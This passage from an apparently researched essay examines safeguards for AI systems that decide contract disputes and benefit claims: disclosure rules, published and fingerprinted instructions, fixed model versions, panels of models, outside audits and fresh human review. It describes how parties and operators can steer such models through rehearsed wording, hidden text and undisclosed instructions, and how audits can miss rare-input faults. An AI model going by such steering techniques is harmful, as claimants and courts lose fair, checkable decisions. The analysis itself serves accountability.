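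This is good evidence that the rest of a contract contains a lot of information about a deleted term. It is weaker evidence about terms that nobody considered, because the parties may have shaped other clauses around a term they negotiated, and those clauses would help a reader recover it. Arbel and Hoffman expect the result to carry over to many terms that the parties could have written but didn't.

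They propose four rules for using such evidence in court:

- The side that offers a model's output must disclose the model, its version, the prompt, the system instructions and the settings.
- It must also describe the "harness", meaning how the model was deployed and which tools it could use. A model with internet access might find news about the dispute itself.
- Courts must punish fabricated output severely and visibly. This includes steering a model towards the desired answer by underhand means, which Arbel and Hoffman compare to bribing an expert.
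- The judge must first decide whether a model's output is any use for the kind of gap in question.

The other side has the same contract, so it can run its own query, and Arbel and Hoffman think this makes the disclosure rule self-enforcing. A lawyer could still try 50 prompts and disclose only the one that helped her client, and everything she disclosed would be true. The judge could require both sides to report how the answer changes under other reasonable prompts, or appoint a neutral expert to run the query.

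The rules would help Lind less, because even if the agency disclosed the name of its model, she could not run a competing query without the instructions and the investigator's note.

Arbel and Hoffman expect companies to start writing "Choice of Model" clauses, which specify the model, harness and prompts to use in resolving disputes about what a contract omits. If a clause names a model without a version, Arbel and Hoffman would apply later versions too, as courts often do when a contract refers to an industry standard. That default would let the developer change what a contract means years after the parties signed it. The parties can avoid this by specifying a fixed version, but only if someone keeps a working copy.

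Such clauses would also move rehearsal to before the contract exists. Both companies could run the draft through the model, see how it would fill each gap, and either add a term or leave the contract as it is. Leaving it might mean that both accept the prediction, or that one side disliked it and kept quiet to save the deal. Arbel and Hoffman want courts to examine the drafting history to find out which. Secret testing could be worse, because a company could adjust an innocent-looking clause so that the model fills a gap in its favour. In Arbel and Hoffman's experiment, changing other terms in a contract changed the model's prediction about the hidden term.

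### Fixing the instructions and the version

A benefits agency could also fix the model and its setup in advance. It would publish the model's instructions with dates and give 30 days' notice of changes, as governments often do with regulations, so that a lawyer could challenge a new instruction before it affected anyone.

The published text also has to be the one in use, which it wasn't during Grok's second failure. A digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a text, can help with this. In practice, changing even a comma changes the fingerprint. If the agency printed the fingerprint of its instructions on Lind's letter, a charity could check it against the published version. The program that calculates it would have to run outside the agency's control, on the text the model actually receives.

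Publication also makes it easier for parties to test their submissions in advance. A government could reduce this problem by publishing everything that affects who should win, such as burdens of proof and definitions, and showing the test files and security measures only to a court or an auditor. Somebody would have to check what is withheld, because an instruction such as "Focus on the most reliable documents" could pass as technical even though it can affect who wins.

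Keeping the model version fixed stops the developer from changing decisions through an update, and stops the agency from switching to a stricter model when money runs short. It also lets a tribunal rerun the case. But it doesn't undo anything the developer did in training, and it keeps old faults in place. It also makes it easier for people to rehearse what to say to the model, because a phrase that works in January will still work in December. An agency could allow updates once a year, after an outside body had run the old and new versions on the same files and published the differences.

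### One channel for both sides

The Association's rule that only submissions count would help Lind if it applied to everyone who communicates with the model about her case. The agency would have to convert every document to plain text, to reveal any hidden sentences, and send her exactly what the model would read. That would include the investigator's note and any question an officer typed into the chat window. She would see before the decision that the lease was missing. Software can do nearly all of this cheaply, though the agency would have to remove some material, such as the name of a frightened witness.

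An open channel doesn't prevent rehearsal, since a letter tested on the system beforehand looks like any other letter. Equal access to the system helps little when the agency can test more drafts than Lind can. A ban on rehearsal would be hard to enforce, because nobody can see how many drafts a lawyer discarded.

A court could instead make wording matter less. Before the model decided, separate software would restate both sides' submissions in the same plain style, and each side would check that the restatement kept all its points. If this halved the effect of wording, testing 20 drafts would raise the agency's chance from 50% to about 59%, instead of the 69% in the earlier example. The Association's checked summaries might already have some of this effect. But whoever controls the restating software can steer the decision, and Lind may be worse than the agency's lawyer at spotting a subtle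 loss.

### Separate control and several models

Letting courts control their own AI system limits the government's ability to steer it, which Albania's arrangement for Diella does not do. It limits the supplier's ability only if the supplier needs the court's permission to install updates, and it doesn't stop the court's own managers from steering the system.

Using several models limits the developer's power more directly. If three models from different developers decide each case by majority vote, a hidden fault in one can't settle a case alone. A party also has to find wording that persuades two models instead of one.

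How much a panel helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. If each of three models gets 10% of cases wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of cases. If they always err together, the majority is still wrong in 10%. In between, suppose all three fail together in 5% of cases, and otherwise err independently just often enough that each still has a 10% error rate. The majority is then wrong in about 5.8%. On 200,000 claims, that is about 11,500 wrong decisions, compared with 5,600 for the independent panel and 20,000 for a single model.

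Arbel and Hoffman's results suggest caution about panels of models, because their models' errors were strongly correlated. They conclude that a panel lets people contest and replicate a result but doesn't independently verify it. Their panel reached no strict majority on 8 of 119 contracts, and they would treat disagreement as a reason for ordinary legal argument. Identifying cases that need argument may also be the best use of a panel in a benefits office. A split vote is one way to find the close cases that Posner wanted people to decide, although a panel won't split when its models share the same mistake.

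A panel of three models does almost nothing to stop the agency operating it from steering the decision. If the agency gives all three models the same harsh instruction, their agreement will only make the result look more reliable than it is. The agency could also choose three strict models.

### Outside audits and fresh decisions

An outside auditor with access to the system can find such an instruction using far fewer files than the roughly 3,000 decisions a charity would need. She can run the same old claims under both the previous and the new instructions. If the new wording changes 5% of all claims from approvals to refusals, and the system gives repeatable answers, a random sample of 200 claims should contain about ten that change. The chance that it contains none is less than 1 in 10,000.

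An auditor restrains an agency only if the agency can't dismiss her, choose which decisions she samples or keep her report secret. She can detect a developer's common mistakes, but probably not a behavior that only a rare input triggers. She can detect that an officer reran a case only if the system records the reruns.

The strongest protection for an individual is fresh review by a person who reads the file without the model's draft and applies the statute even where the agency's instructions differ. The Association's arbitrator doesn't provide this review, because she works from the software's summaries and analysis.

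The time that fresh review takes depends on how many people ask for it. If officers used to spend an hour on each of the 200,000 claims, replacing them with a model saves 200,000 hours. A disputed claim might take a reviewer two hours.

| Share of the 80,000 refused claimants who ask for review | Hours of review | Share of the original saving left |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16,000 | 92% |
| 50% | 80,000 | 60% |
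| 100% | 160,000 | 20% |

The agency therefore keeps most of its saving as long as few people use their right, which gives it a reason to make the right hard to find. A low rate of requests is therefore poor evidence that people are satisfied. A legislature could weaken the incentive by making the agency pay for a fixed number of reviews each year, whether or not anyone asked.

Some of those reviews could cover claims chosen at random. If officers decided 2% of all claims from scratch, without seeing the model's answer, they would spend 4,000 hours and produce 4,000 decisions to compare with the model's. The sample would include many people who would never appeal, and it would be large enough to reliably detect a five-point difference in approval rates. A few officers would also keep the skill of deciding claims, which Sales fears people will lose.

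### The arrangements compared

The table assumes that each arrangement works as intended and is the only one the agency uses. "Operator" means the body that runs the system and writes its instructions.

| Arrangement | Parties | Operator | Developer | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, dated instructions | Free, and better able to rehearse | Restrained from crude or secret changes | Free | Partly restrained, because others can see which rule applied |
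| Fixed model version | Free, with a stable target for rehearsal | Restrained from switching models | Restrained after the purchase, not before | Free |
| One open channel | Restrained from private contact and hidden text | Free to write general instructions | Free | Restrained from asking private questions |
| Equal access for rehearsal | Partly restrained, since the richer side can test more | Partly restrained if it is also a party | Free | Free |
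| Control by the courts | Free | Ministry restrained, court managers free | Restrained if updates need permission | Free |
| Several models | Partly restrained | Free | Restrained unless the models share faults | Free to rerun all of them |
| Outside audit | Mostly free | Restrained from broad changes | Restrained from common faults | Restrained if the system records every run |
| Fresh human review on request | Gain little from wording tailored to the model | Restrained if the reviewer can ignore its instructions | Restrained in the cases reviewed | Restrained, but the reviewer is free |
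| Small disputes, by consent | Have less to gain | Restrained only if people can go elsewhere | As for the operator | Has less to gain |

Published instructions, a fixed version and an open channel are cheap, and each limits steering by a different person. But an agency can still adopt a harsh rule in public, and a party can still rehearse. An audit and fresh human review address much of what remains, but they cost more and require the agency to give outsiders access and authority. Lind would probably benefit most from the list of what the model read and a reviewer who isn't bound by the agency's instructions, because together they would deal with the missing lease and the altered burden of proof.

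The table leaves out the people who can change the arrangements. A ministry that can shorten the notice period, replace the auditor or redefine what counts as a fresh review can remove each restraint when it becomes inconvenient. The Association has similar power in its own system, because its rules allow only the Association to interpret and apply them. Companies that dislike the result can take their next dispute elsewhere. Benefit claimants can't, so they would need the arrangements to be in a statute that the agency can't amend and a court can enforce.
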